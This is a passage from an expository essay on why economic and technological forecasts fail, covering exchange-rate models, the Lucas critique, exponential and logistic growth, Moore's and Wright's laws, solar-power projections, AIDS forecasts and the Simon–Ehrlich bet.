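| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against ten currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

These errors give the models a skill of between −0.38 and −0.82 for the mark. The main versions of the models, which included money supplies and incomes, also failed to beat the no-change forecast at any horizon. Purely statistical methods that extrapolated from past exchange rates generally did no better.

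The no-change forecast that beat the models was itself poor. Meese and Rogoff write that it "does not predict well". An American importer who owed yen worth $1 million at the current exchange rate, due in a year, could easily have ended up paying $1.18 million.

The test was also short, with fewer than five separate twelve-month periods in its 56 months, and Meese and Rogoff concluded only that the models were not significantly better than no change. A few variants did beat no change. For example, the sticky-price model did so by 3.4 percentage points for the yen against the mark a year ahead, but not for the pound against either currency.

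### Why the models might have failed

The models used the actual values of their inputs, so errors in forecasting money supplies or interest rates could not have caused their failure. Meese and Rogoff considered several other explanations.

One possible explanation for the models' failure was estimation error. The first forecasts relied on only 45 months of data, which is very little for estimating up to seven coefficients along with seasonal patterns. In a companion study, Meese and Rogoff took a range of coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. No combination beat the no-change forecast at horizons under twelve months, so short samples were probably not the main problem.

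The coefficients might also have changed during the 1970s, with two oil shocks and several changes in economic policy. But the models still lost when Meese and Rogoff looked only at forecasts from November 1978 onward, after a major change in how the United States intervened in currency markets. The models also used long-term interest rates or past inflation in place of expected inflation, which nobody can observe, and these may have been poor substitutes. Meese and Rogoff could not say which problem mattered most.

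In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect an economic model's coefficients to change. The coefficients summarize people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. When a government adopts a new policy, those expectations and decisions change, and the old coefficients no longer apply. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90 percent of what they regard as their lasting income and save any temporary gains. An economist who can see only total income will find that spending rises with each extra dollar of income by

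0.9 × variance of lasting income / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income)

If lasting income accounts for three quarters of the total variance, the estimate is about 68 cents. If the government then hands out one-off tax rebates that reduce that share to half, the estimate drops to 45 cents. An economist who uses the old estimate to predict the effect of the rebates will expect far too much spending, even though it was accurate when rebates were rare.

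Lucas aimed this argument at predictions of what a new policy would do. He thought the short-term forecasts of his day were good and would get better, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating their models and adjusting them for recent errors. These updates let a model keep up with slowly changing behavior for a few months, but they don't help it predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Climate modelers don't have this problem, because the physics stays the same whatever people expect.

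The Lucas critique can't fully explain the exchange-rate result. Meese and Rogoff re-estimated their models every month, much as the successful forecasters Lucas described did, and the models still lost to a forecast of no change, even one month ahead.

### Why a correct model might also lose

Engel and West (2004) showed in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* that even an exactly correct model of exchange rates might barely beat a forecast of no change.

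Their argument treats a currency as an asset, like a share in a company. People will pay more for it today if they expect it to be worth more later, so the exchange rate depends both on present conditions and on next quarter's expected rate:

sₜ = (1 − b)xₜ + b Eₜ[sₜ₊₁]

Here x stands for the fundamentals, such as relative money supplies and incomes, and Eₜ means what people expect given what they know at time t. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. Next quarter's rate depends in the same way on the quarter after that, and repeated substitution gives

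sₜ = (1 − b)(xₜ + b Eₜ[xₜ₊₁] + b² Eₜ[xₜ₊₂] + …)

If b is 0.9, present conditions get 10 percent of the weight. The first four quarters together get 34 percent, and later quarters get the remaining 66 percent. Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, derive a b of about 0.9 from estimates of how strongly the demand for money responds to interest rates. They chose a low estimate of that response, so the true b may be higher.

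Now suppose the fundamentals are fairly predictable, because half of each quarter's change tends to repeat in the next quarter. The change in the exchange rate is then

Δsₜ = [0.5(1 − b) / (1 − 0.5b)] Δxₜ₋₁ + [1 / (1 − 0.5b)] εₜ

The first term uses last quarter's change in the fundamentals, which a forecaster already knows. The second contains ε, the unexpected part of this quarter's change. As b approaches 1, the first term approaches 0 and the second approaches 2ε. When news arrives, people work out what it implies for later quarters and the exchange rate moves by the full amount at once, leaving hardly anything to predict by the next quarter.

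The table shows how much of the no-change forecast's squared error a perfect model could remove one quarter ahead under these assumptions.

| Discount factor b | Weight on the present quarter | Squared error removed by a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.003% |

Engel and West also calculated how much data it would take to detect a link between successive changes in the rate. It would take about 55 quarters with b at 0.5, and about 1,600 quarters, or 400 years, with b at 0.9. The major currencies have floated for only a little over 200 quarters.

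Even the sticky-price model, in which a currency overshoots after a change in the money supply and then comes partway back, implies that exchange rate changes are barely predictable. Engel and colleagues calculate that, for realistic parameter values, this return accounts for only 1.2 percent of the variation in quarterly changes, and for at most 2.7 percent at any horizon.

This differs from the argument that traders compete away every predictable profit. That argument implies that currencies with high interest rates should tend to lose enough value to cancel the extra interest, so exchange rates would not quite follow a random walk.

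If Engel and West are right, failing to beat a no-change forecast is weak evidence against a theory of exchange rates, because a correct theory would usually fail the same test. The failure is still a good reason not to rely on the theory's forecasts, since even a correct theory gives almost no help to someone who has to buy yen next year if its forecasts reduce the squared error by only 0.3 percent.

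A theory which implies that fundamentals will forecast exchange rates poorly has to be tested another way. If exchange rates reflect expected fundamentals, they should help to predict those fundamentals. Engel and West found some evidence of this for the dollar against the currencies of six other large economies between 1974 and 2001. The link was modest, but clearer than the one from fundamentals to exchange rates. They acknowledge that large shocks that economists cannot observe could also explain all their results. Another paper, *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model*, argues that a discount factor of one would make exchange rates and fundamentals move together in ways that the data contradict.

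### What discounting does not explain

Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, accepted that discounting might explain why fundamentals are of so little use in forecasting, but pointed out that it did not explain the 1983 result. The models in that test used the actual values of their inputs, including interest rates, which already reflect people's expectations, and they still fit badly. Rogoff concluded that the coefficients were unstable, the models were wrong, or there was some other fault.

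Engel and colleagues had objected that the result of the 1983 test depends on how one writes the equation. An economist can replace the interest rates with the forward rate, the price traders agree on today for currency they will exchange later. The model is mathematically the same, but the variance of its errors is 121 times smaller. Rogoff answered that the forward rate moves almost exactly with the current exchange rate, so this amounts to explaining the exchange rate with itself. He was right, so the Engel–West argument is a valid excuse for the models' failure as unconditional forecasts but not as conditional projections.

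Rogoff saw limited success. At horizons of more than two years, the models had beaten a forecast of no change in his own work with Meese. They also explained which way currencies move just after a central bank announces a change in interest rates. The currencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada followed the world prices of the commodities those countries export, even out of sample. But for most major currencies at horizons of a month to a year, the models still had little to offer.

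### Better explanations since 2000

Exchange rate models now fit much better. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2025) uses an updated model to explain monthly changes in the dollar against seven currencies. The model includes inflation-adjusted interest rates, inflation, the American trade balance, and measures of financial risk and of demand for safe dollar assets. It explained between 24 and 38 percent of the variation from 1999 to 2023. A version without the measure of demand for safe assets explained only 5 to 14 percent of the variation from 1973 to 1998.

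Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to the trust people now have in central banks to control inflation. After 1999, an extra percentage point of American inflation was associated with a dollar about a third of a percent stronger in the same month, presumably because traders expected higher interest rates to follow. Before 1999, higher inflation had almost no such effect. As Lucas would have expected, the change in policy meant that even a forecaster who had measured the effect of inflation perfectly in the 1980s would have had the wrong coefficient 20 years later.

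The model does much worse for the Swiss franc and the Japanese yen, explaining 11 and 8 percent of the variation. For the yen, it also gets the direction of some effects wrong. Engel and Wu offer plausible explanations, including long periods of falling prices in both countries. But they did not predict these exceptions, which makes the explanations harder to test.

When Engel and Wu repeated the 1983 test, their model did significantly better than a forecast of no change for all seven currencies. They point out that this tests fit, not forecasting, because the model again receives each month's actual inputs. To forecast the dollar's value next month with it, someone would first have to forecast next month's interest rates and any financial panic.

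Their benchmark was also easier to beat than it looks. Engel and Wu used monthly average exchange rates, so their no-change forecast is the previous month's average. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that the rate on the last day of the previous month is a better benchmark because it is more recent. If daily rates follow a random walk, using that closing rate reduces the squared error by 44 percent. A forecast based only on the closing rate could therefore be more accurate than a model that explains at most 38 percent of the variation, even though the model uses interest rates and inflation from the month being forecast.

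Forecasters with a clear mechanism in mind can still get the direction wrong. According to Advisor Perspectives' *US Dollar Tug of War* (2026), most expected American tariffs to support the dollar in 2025, but the dollar fell by about 10 percent in the first few months of the year.

### Small gains in real forecasts

*Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* (Filippou, Rapach and colleagues, 2026) reports machine-learning models that beat the no-change forecast without using future inputs. The models forecast ten currencies against the dollar one month ahead from 1995 to 2020. They used ten features of each economy, such as inflation and interest rates, and allowed the effect of each to vary with six measures of global conditions, including turbulence in currency markets.

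The forecasts used rates from the end of each month, which avoided the problem with monthly averages. Their squared error was 1.86 percent lower than that of the no-change forecast. If assuming no change gives a typical error of 3 percent, theirs would be 2.97 percent. In simulated portfolios, Filippou and colleagues found that even this small improvement was worth the equivalent of an extra 2 to 4.5 percentage points of return a year. The forecasts improved most when markets were in turmoil, which suggests that traders pay more attention to fundamentals at such times.

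In *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve paper, Kılıç (2025) points out that Filippou and colleagues used both new data and new methods, so one can't tell which helped. Kılıç kept to the standard fundamentals and changed only the method, using a model that combines them into 12,000 variables. With just twelve months of training data, this model had squared errors up to 97 percent smaller than those of an ordinary regression, but the regression was a very weak benchmark. The complex model beat a forecast of no change for at most three of eight currencies, and its average skill across all eight was never above zero, however Kılıç adjusted it.

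The wider literature gives a similar picture. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 measures of forecast error from about 50 papers. On average, the models' errors were 4.2 percent larger than those of the no-change forecast. The method made a difference:

- Models based on purchasing power parity had errors about 7 percent smaller than the standard monetary models.
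- Analyzing many countries together reduced errors by about 3 percent.
- Nonlinear models had errors about 5 percent larger than simple linear ones.
- Forecasts did better against no change at longer horizons.

The advantage at longer horizons makes sense for purchasing power parity. Rogoff cites evidence that departures from it take two to four years to shrink by half. Suppose a currency is 20 percent too expensive, half the gap closes in three years, and the exchange rate does all the adjusting. In the first month it should fall by about 0.4 percent, which is hard to detect when random monthly movements are 3 percent. Over three years it should fall by 10 percent, while the random movements add up to about 18 percent. The mechanism is equally strong throughout, but its effect builds up faster than the noise. The same is true of global warming, although for exchange rates the effect is still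 smaller than the noise after three years.

### Inflation and the models built after Lucas

Exchange rates might be unusually hard to forecast because currency traders set prices by looking ahead. Inflation moves more slowly, and economists have long had a mechanism for it, in which low unemployment makes firms compete for workers, wages rise, and prices follow. Yet according to Engel and Wu, Atkeson and Ohanian found in 2001 that the inflation rate over the past year predicted future inflation better than a range of other variables did.

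An effective central bank could produce this result. Suppose inflation is at the bank's target of 2 percent and a rise in the price of oil is about to add one percentage point. The bank anticipates this and raises interest rates enough to offset it, so inflation stays at 2 percent. A forecaster who considered oil prices but left out the bank's response would have predicted 3 percent and lost to a forecast of no change, even though oil pushed prices up as expected.

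This explanation applies only while the central bank keeps inflation under control. In the 1970s, when central banks responded too weakly, the causes of inflation should have been easier to see in the data. Poor forecasts from a period of stable inflation are therefore weak evidence of whether the forecaster understood what causes inflation.

After the Lucas critique, economists built models that describe people's expectations and the central bank's behavior explicitly. They hoped that the remaining coefficients, such as those measuring people's patience, would stay the same when policy changed. For exchange rates, this has not led to better forecasts. Jackson and Magkonis find that the errors of such models, relative to those of a no-change forecast, are about 6 percent larger than those of simple linear models. Their category also includes purely statistical systems of equations, so it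 is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the theory. But larger models have more coefficients to estimate, and each estimate can be wrong. Purchasing power parity, the most successful approach in their survey, needs little more than price levels in two countries and a rough idea of how fast the gap between them closes.

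## Forecasts built on exponential growth

Everyone who tested the exchange-rate models agreed on what "no change" meant, but the phrase has several meanings when a quantity is already growing. Two people with opposite expectations can therefore both claim to be following the base rate.

According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*, the world had about 2,800 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2025. About 634 GW of this was new, 12 percent more than the world had added in 2024. Someone who wants to assume that nothing will change has at least four options:

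| What stays the same | Solar capacity at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 2,800 GW |
| The amount added each year (634 GW) | 5,970 GW |
| The growth rate of annual additions (12%) | 7,310 GW |
| The growth rate of total capacity (29%) | 10,110 GW |

Nobody expects the world to stop building solar panels, but the other three are all reasonable extrapolations. The past figures can't show which rate will stay constant. To judge that, a forecaster needs some idea of what drives the growth and what could stop it.

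### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every period. At a rate of r per year, it doubles every 0.693/r years. A new disease spreads this way at first, because each infected person infects a certain number of others.

Unlike the bare trend, this mechanism also gives a reason to expect a slowdown, since more and more of the people whom an infected person meets will already have the disease. If K people can catch it and they all stay infectious, the number infected, N, follows

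dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The term in brackets is the share of people who are still uninfected. The solution is the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at K. The table shows two epidemics that start with 100 cases and at first double every week. One can reach 100,000 people and the other 10 million.

| Week | Limit of 100,000 | Limit of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
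| 2 | 399 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,576 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 6,021 | 6,396 |
| 8 | 20,398 | 25,535 |
| 12 | 80,393 | 393,487 |
| 20 | 99,905 | 9,129,365 |

After four weeks the counts differ by 1.5 percent, far less than the usual error in counting cases. On a logistic curve, cases fall short of exponential growth by almost exactly the percentage of the limit they have reached. So if case counts are accurate only to within 10 percent, the slowdown can't be seen until about a tenth of the people who can catch the disease have it.

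So early data can give the growth rate, but the limit has to come from another source, such as the size of the population. This applies to any trend line drawn through early growth, including those for AI. But the limit affects the final size more than the timing. Raising it a hundredfold delays the halfway point by only 6.6 doubling times, which here is less than seven weeks.

### Moore's forecast of 1965

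The most famous exponential forecast was based on very little data. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. According to *1965*, a page by the Computer History Museum, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The lowest-cost number of components had doubled about once a year and stood at roughly 50 or 60. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which required ten more doublings.

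Moore also checked whether anything would prevent this growth. Manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 of them would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making such chips without defects, and he argued that a flat circuit has enough surface to get rid of its heat. These checks gave him a reason to think the line could continue for ten years. They don't explain why the number should double every year rather than every two or three, and Moore took that rate from the line.

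The number of components per chip doubled nine times in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so the forecast was about twice the true number of around 33,000. A forecast that assumed chips would gain as many components each year as they had in 1965 would have given fewer than 400.

In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to one doubling every two years. At his earlier rate, he would have expected about 69 billion components by 1995, when an Intel Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors. Transistor counts kept growing even after single processors stopped getting faster.

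The success of Moore's forecast is also weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks, because chip makers adopted the forecast as a target. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasting the weather or an epidemic's natural course does not influence the outcome in this way.

### Learning by production

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different law in 1936. He found that the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them:

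cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here B is a constant and w measures how fast the factory learns. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage, which is 20 percent if w is 0.32. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improvements in making a fixed design. Later researchers applied his law to whole industries whose designs kept changing. They also generalized Moore's law into the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the volume of production.

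Wright's law comes with a mechanism, which is that people who make more of something find cheaper ways to make it. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) adds that theoretical models can produce the formula. But a correlation between cost and production doesn't prove that production lowers cost, because low prices also raise sales.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but did so badly out of sample that they dropped it from the comparison. Accuracy varied about ten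 times more between technologies than between laws.

Wright's law also had an advantage a real forecaster would lack, because its forecasts used the actual production of later years, much as Meese and Rogoff gave exchange-rate models the actual interest rates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

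The economist Devendra Sahal had explained why the two laws are hard to tell apart. If production grows exponentially, costs that fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production also fall by a fixed percentage each year. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, costs fall by about 7 percent a year, and both laws fit perfectly.

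The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing. If annual output in this example stays flat from now on, the next doubling of cumulative output takes almost five years and the one after that almost ten. After 14.5 years, Wright's law gives a 36 percent fall in cost, while Moore's gives 66 percent. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of this kind, because production of nearly everything in their sample had grown roughly exponentially. Their data therefore provide little evidence about the situation in which knowing the mechanism would help most.

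### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, the model behind the constant-growth forecast, in which each year's random shock adds to the earlier ones. If m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, τ the horizon in years, and K the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

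K² × (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3)

The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates at long horizons. For a ten-year forecast, using 33 past changes instead of five reduces the expected squared error by about three quarters.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as expected but were roughly twice as large, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They adjusted the formula for this and applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. Their figures imply the following:

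| Years after 2013 | Middle forecast, per watt | Typical error | Chance of a price no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | a factor of 1.2 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | a factor of 1.6 | 14% |
| 17 | $0.15 | a factor of 2.8 | 5% |

The price of solar panels is harder to predict further into the future, but we can be more confident that they will be cheaper than today. This is because the trend grows faster than the random variation around it, as it does with global warming.

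These results apply only to technologies that keep improving, because Farmer and Lafond selected for that. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. That was reasonable for studying how improvement works, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Someone forecasting the costs of a new technology today should therefore expect larger errors than the formula gives.

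### Solar power against the official forecasts

Solar prices had been rising for a few years when Nagy and colleagues made their own forecast, using data up to 2009. They followed the long-run decline rather than the recent rise, and it implied that solar electricity would get roughly 10 percent cheaper each year. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency that allow a rough check. At that rate, installations would have become 79 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2025. They became 88 percent cheaper, so the forecast was too cautious but far more accurate than assuming constant prices.

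Official forecasts of global solar installations did much worse. The trade journal pv magazine describes a study of every edition of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. Their projections were mostly accurate for total energy demand but far too low for the growth of solar power. Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW.

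The IEA has a partial defense, because many of its figures are conditional projections. One scenario in its 2025 outlook, for example, includes only the policies governments have already adopted, and pv magazine reports that annual additions in that scenario stay near their 2024 level. But that doesn't excuse using such figures as forecasts for 30 years while governments kept adding policies and prices kept falling.

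*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 GW of new solar power in 2026, 14 percent less than in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. Totals vary by source. *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) gives a 2025 figure 30 GW higher than the IEA's. If the IEA's estimate is right, a forecast of the same additions as in 2025 would have been 16 percent too high, and a forecast of another year of 12 percent growth would have been 30 percent too high.

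This time the IEA anticipated the drop. In late 2025 it forecast a decline to just over 500 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) lists a slowdown in China among the agency's reasons. In June 2025 China had replaced fixed payments for solar power with auctions, and developers hurried to finish their projects before the change. Some of the record growth in 2025 therefore came from projects that would otherwise have been finished in 2026. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that China's installations are now on course to fall by 37 percent, from 383 to 243 GW.

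A growth curve fitted to annual totals could not have shown any of this. Someone who knew why developers were building so fast had good reason to expect a fall, but that knowledge was not enough to predict its size. BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW in August 2026, more than a year after the auctions began.

### A bell curve for AIDS

The solar forecasters mostly failed to predict that growth would continue. In 1990 two epidemiologists, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, made a similar mistake about AIDS in the United States. They relied on Farr's law, which the British statistician William Farr had proposed in 1840. It holds that new cases in an epidemic rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell curve.

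Bregman and Langmuir fitted the curve to six annual counts, which rose from 920 new cases in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. On a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's keeps shrinking by a constant factor. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, gives this factor as 0.8647. The projection for 1988 was 1.137 times the count for 1987. The next ratio was therefore 1.137 × 0.8647 = 0.983, and the one after that 0.850:

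| Year | Ratio to previous year | Projected new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.137 | 21,978 |
| 1989 | 0.983 | 21,604 |
| 1990 | 0.850 | 18,363 |
| 1995 | 0.411 | 921 |

They concluded that the epidemic would end after about 200,000 cases. By January 1990, doctors had already reported more than 120,000. The total passed 500,000 in 1995, the year they had projected that new cases would almost stop. A broader official definition of AIDS, introduced in 1993, accounts for part of the excess, but the projection would have failed even under the old definition.

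The curve left out HIV infections. AIDS usually develops many years after a person catches HIV, so the cases of the 1990s came largely from infections that had already happened. Surveys in the late 1980s suggested that roughly a million Americans had HIV, about five times the total number of AIDS cases the curve projected. Nishiura also describes Japanese forecasts that assumed a typical delay of about eight and a half years. With that delay and no effective treatment, half of those million people would develop AIDS within eight and a half years of infection, even if nobody else caught the virus. Critics used the surveys to argue against the projection immediately after it appeared.

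The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) used a method that did include the delay. It estimated how many people had caught HIV in each past year and multiplied each number by the share who would develop AIDS after a given time:

AIDS cases in year t = sum over past years s of (infections in year s) × (share who develop AIDS after t − s years)

According to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, the CDC's projections were also wrong at first, in this case too high, but they came closer to the reported numbers as estimates of the infections and the delay improved. Better measurements of these quantities could not have corrected the bell curve, because it did not use them.

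The Japanese forecasts used a reasonable mechanism for how HIV leads to AIDS, but they were far too high because their inputs were unreasonable. The forecasters assumed that new infections would grow linearly, and they estimated the number of undiagnosed infections from a ratio that measured something else.

Exponential reasoning gave the right warning about COVID-19 in early 2020, since 100 infections that double every three days become about 100,000 in a month. Forecasts of the epidemic's eventual size were much less reliable, partly because, as *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* explains, nobody knew the new virus's infection rate. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* (Pacheco-Barrios, Cardenas-Rojas and colleagues, 2020) applied Farr's law, which treats an epidemic as a single bell curve, to the data up to April 10, but one such curve can't describe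 an epidemic that returns in waves.

### How many doublings are left

A long run of past doublings is not enough reason to trust an exponential forecast. Moore had seen only four or five doublings when he forecast ten more, and annual AIDS cases had also doubled more than four times before Bregman and Langmuir forecast that they would peak. A longer record makes the estimated growth rate more accurate, as Farmer and Lafond's formula shows, but it helps little in predicting when the growth will end.

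Moore knew more about what could end the growth. A one-inch round wafer had room for almost 200,000 components at the spacing manufacturers had already achieved. That allowed between 11 and 12 doublings from where he started, and his forecast needed ten. He also knew that the growth was continuing because every manufacturer could save money by adding components. For AIDS, the number of people already infected would have been a similar check, and it pointed to a much larger epidemic than the curve did.

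Human responses are harder to include in an exponential growth forecast than physical quantities such as the area of a wafer. The 2014 Ebola projection, for instance, proved far too high once people and governments reacted to the epidemic.

Solar power is now close enough to a limit for the number of remaining doublings to matter. It supplies 9 percent of the world's electricity, three times its share five years ago, which means the share has doubled about every three years. At that pace, it would reach 100 percent in about 11 years, after another 3.5 doublings. Exponential growth could therefore continue into the early 2030s, but not to 2040 unless the world uses far more electricity than it does now. The practical limit may come sooner, because panels in the same region all produce at midday. In several large markets, operators already have to switch off solar plants at that hour to avoid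 overloading the grid.

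## Feedbacks the forecasters left out

The more solar panels a region has, the less the next one earns, because the extra midday power pushes the price down. This is a damping feedback, because growth in solar power slows further growth. An amplifying feedback speeds up the change that started it. When snow melts, the darker ground beneath absorbs more sunlight, which warms the air and melts more snow.

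Suppose a change has a direct effect D, and every unit of effect causes a further f units. The total is

D + fD + f²D + … = D / (1 − f)

With f at −0.5, the total effect is two thirds of the direct effect, so a forecaster who leaves out the feedback will be 50 percent too high. With f at 0.5, the total is twice the direct effect, and with f at 0.9 it is ten times. If f is 1 or above, the effect keeps growing until something else stops it. The formula gives the final effect but not how long it takes to arrive, and for forecasts of scarcity the delay often matters more.

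### A shortage with and without time to respond

Suppose a town burns 100 tonnes of firewood a month, and deliveries fall to 80 tonnes a month after a nearby forest closes. The merchants have 100 tonnes in store, so a forecaster calculates that the town will run out in five months.

The price then rises by 40 percent. For every 10 percent increase, households burn 2 tonnes less and woodcutters farther away find it worth delivering 3 tonnes more. The shortage ends when use has fallen to 92 tonnes and deliveries have risen to the same amount.

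But these responses take time. Say households cut back after one month, while the woodcutters first have to buy trucks and clear roads. The store loses 20 tonnes in the first month and 12 tonnes in each later month until the extra wood arrives.

| Months until the extra wood arrives | Wood left in store at that point |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56 tonnes |
| 6 | 20 tonnes |
| 12 | None (the store is empty after 7.7 months) |

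With a twelve-month delay, the town has more than four months of real shortage. Households then have to cut their use by the whole 20 tonnes, and for that the price has to double from its original level. The forecaster left out the same feedback in every row, but the alarming forecast was still roughly right in the last one.

### *The Population Bomb*

In *The Population Bomb*, the best-known modern forecast of scarcity, the Stanford biologist Ehrlich (1968) wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which he changed to the 1970s and 1980s in the revised edition of 1971. He also predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

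The argument started from the world's population growth of 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles the population every 35 years. In many poor countries, the population was doubling every 20 to 30 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, electricity and number of doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. Ehrlich thought that food production in poor countries was already falling further behind each year.

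Ehrlich was nearly right about population for a generation. There were about 3.7 billion people in 1970, and doubling every 35 years would have made that 6.7 billion in 2000, when there were actually about 6.2 billion. The gap became large only later, because birth rates fell in most of the poor countries where he had seen "no sign" of a decline. At the same doubling rate, there would be 11.2 billion people in 2026, but there are about 8.3 billion.

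The bigger mistake was about food. Farmers in India and Pakistan began planting new high-yield wheat in the mid-1960s, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. The new wheat raised food production within a few harvests, while a fall in birth rates takes decades to slow population growth much. Fear of famine helped bring about the increase, because governments and foundations paid for the new seeds and fertilizer in expectation of shortages.

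Famines occurred in both decades, and millions of malnourished children died of diseases they might otherwise have survived, so the number who starved depends on how starvation is defined. The death rate is a less ambiguous test. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate, but the rate fell.

An earlier population forecast included an amplifying feedback but no damping one. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues observed that the growth rate had itself been rising as the population grew. They fitted the curve

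population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which becomes infinite on November 13, 2026. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, only about a tenth too high. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the real figure. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that many countries now worry about falling birth rates instead.

### The bet on five metals

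The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich had ignored how people respond to scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, recycle it, use less or find a substitute. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and let Ehrlich choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. After ten years, the loser would pay the difference between $1,000 and the basket's inflation-adjusted price. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

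The result depended heavily on the starting date. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. With 25-year bets, he would have won 59.5 percent.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because the 99 periods overlap. One price boom can produce up to ten wins for Ehrlich, and the data cover only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Simon would have won five of ten decades by large margins. So the odds were close to even, and Econlib's *A longer term Simon-Ehrlich bet* points out that Simon always admitted he could lose.

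The result of the bet also depends on how price is measured. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re-examined*, measured how long people had to work to buy the metals, left out the war years, and found that Simon would have won 69.9 percent of the time. Suppose a metal's inflation-adjusted price rises 15 percent over ten years, while inflation-adjusted hourly wages rise 22 percent. Ehrlich wins the original bet, although the metal now takes 6 percent less working time to buy. Working time is a reasonable measure of how well off people are, but it gives Simon credit for rising wages, whatever caused them.

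Copper's price and output since 1900 are better evidence for Simon's mechanism than the bet. Kirchner finds in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that copper was cheaper in 2024 than in 1900 after inflation, though three of the five metals in the bet were not. The world now mines roughly 40 times as much copper a year as it did in 1900. If supply had not responded, that much extra demand would have raised the price greatly.

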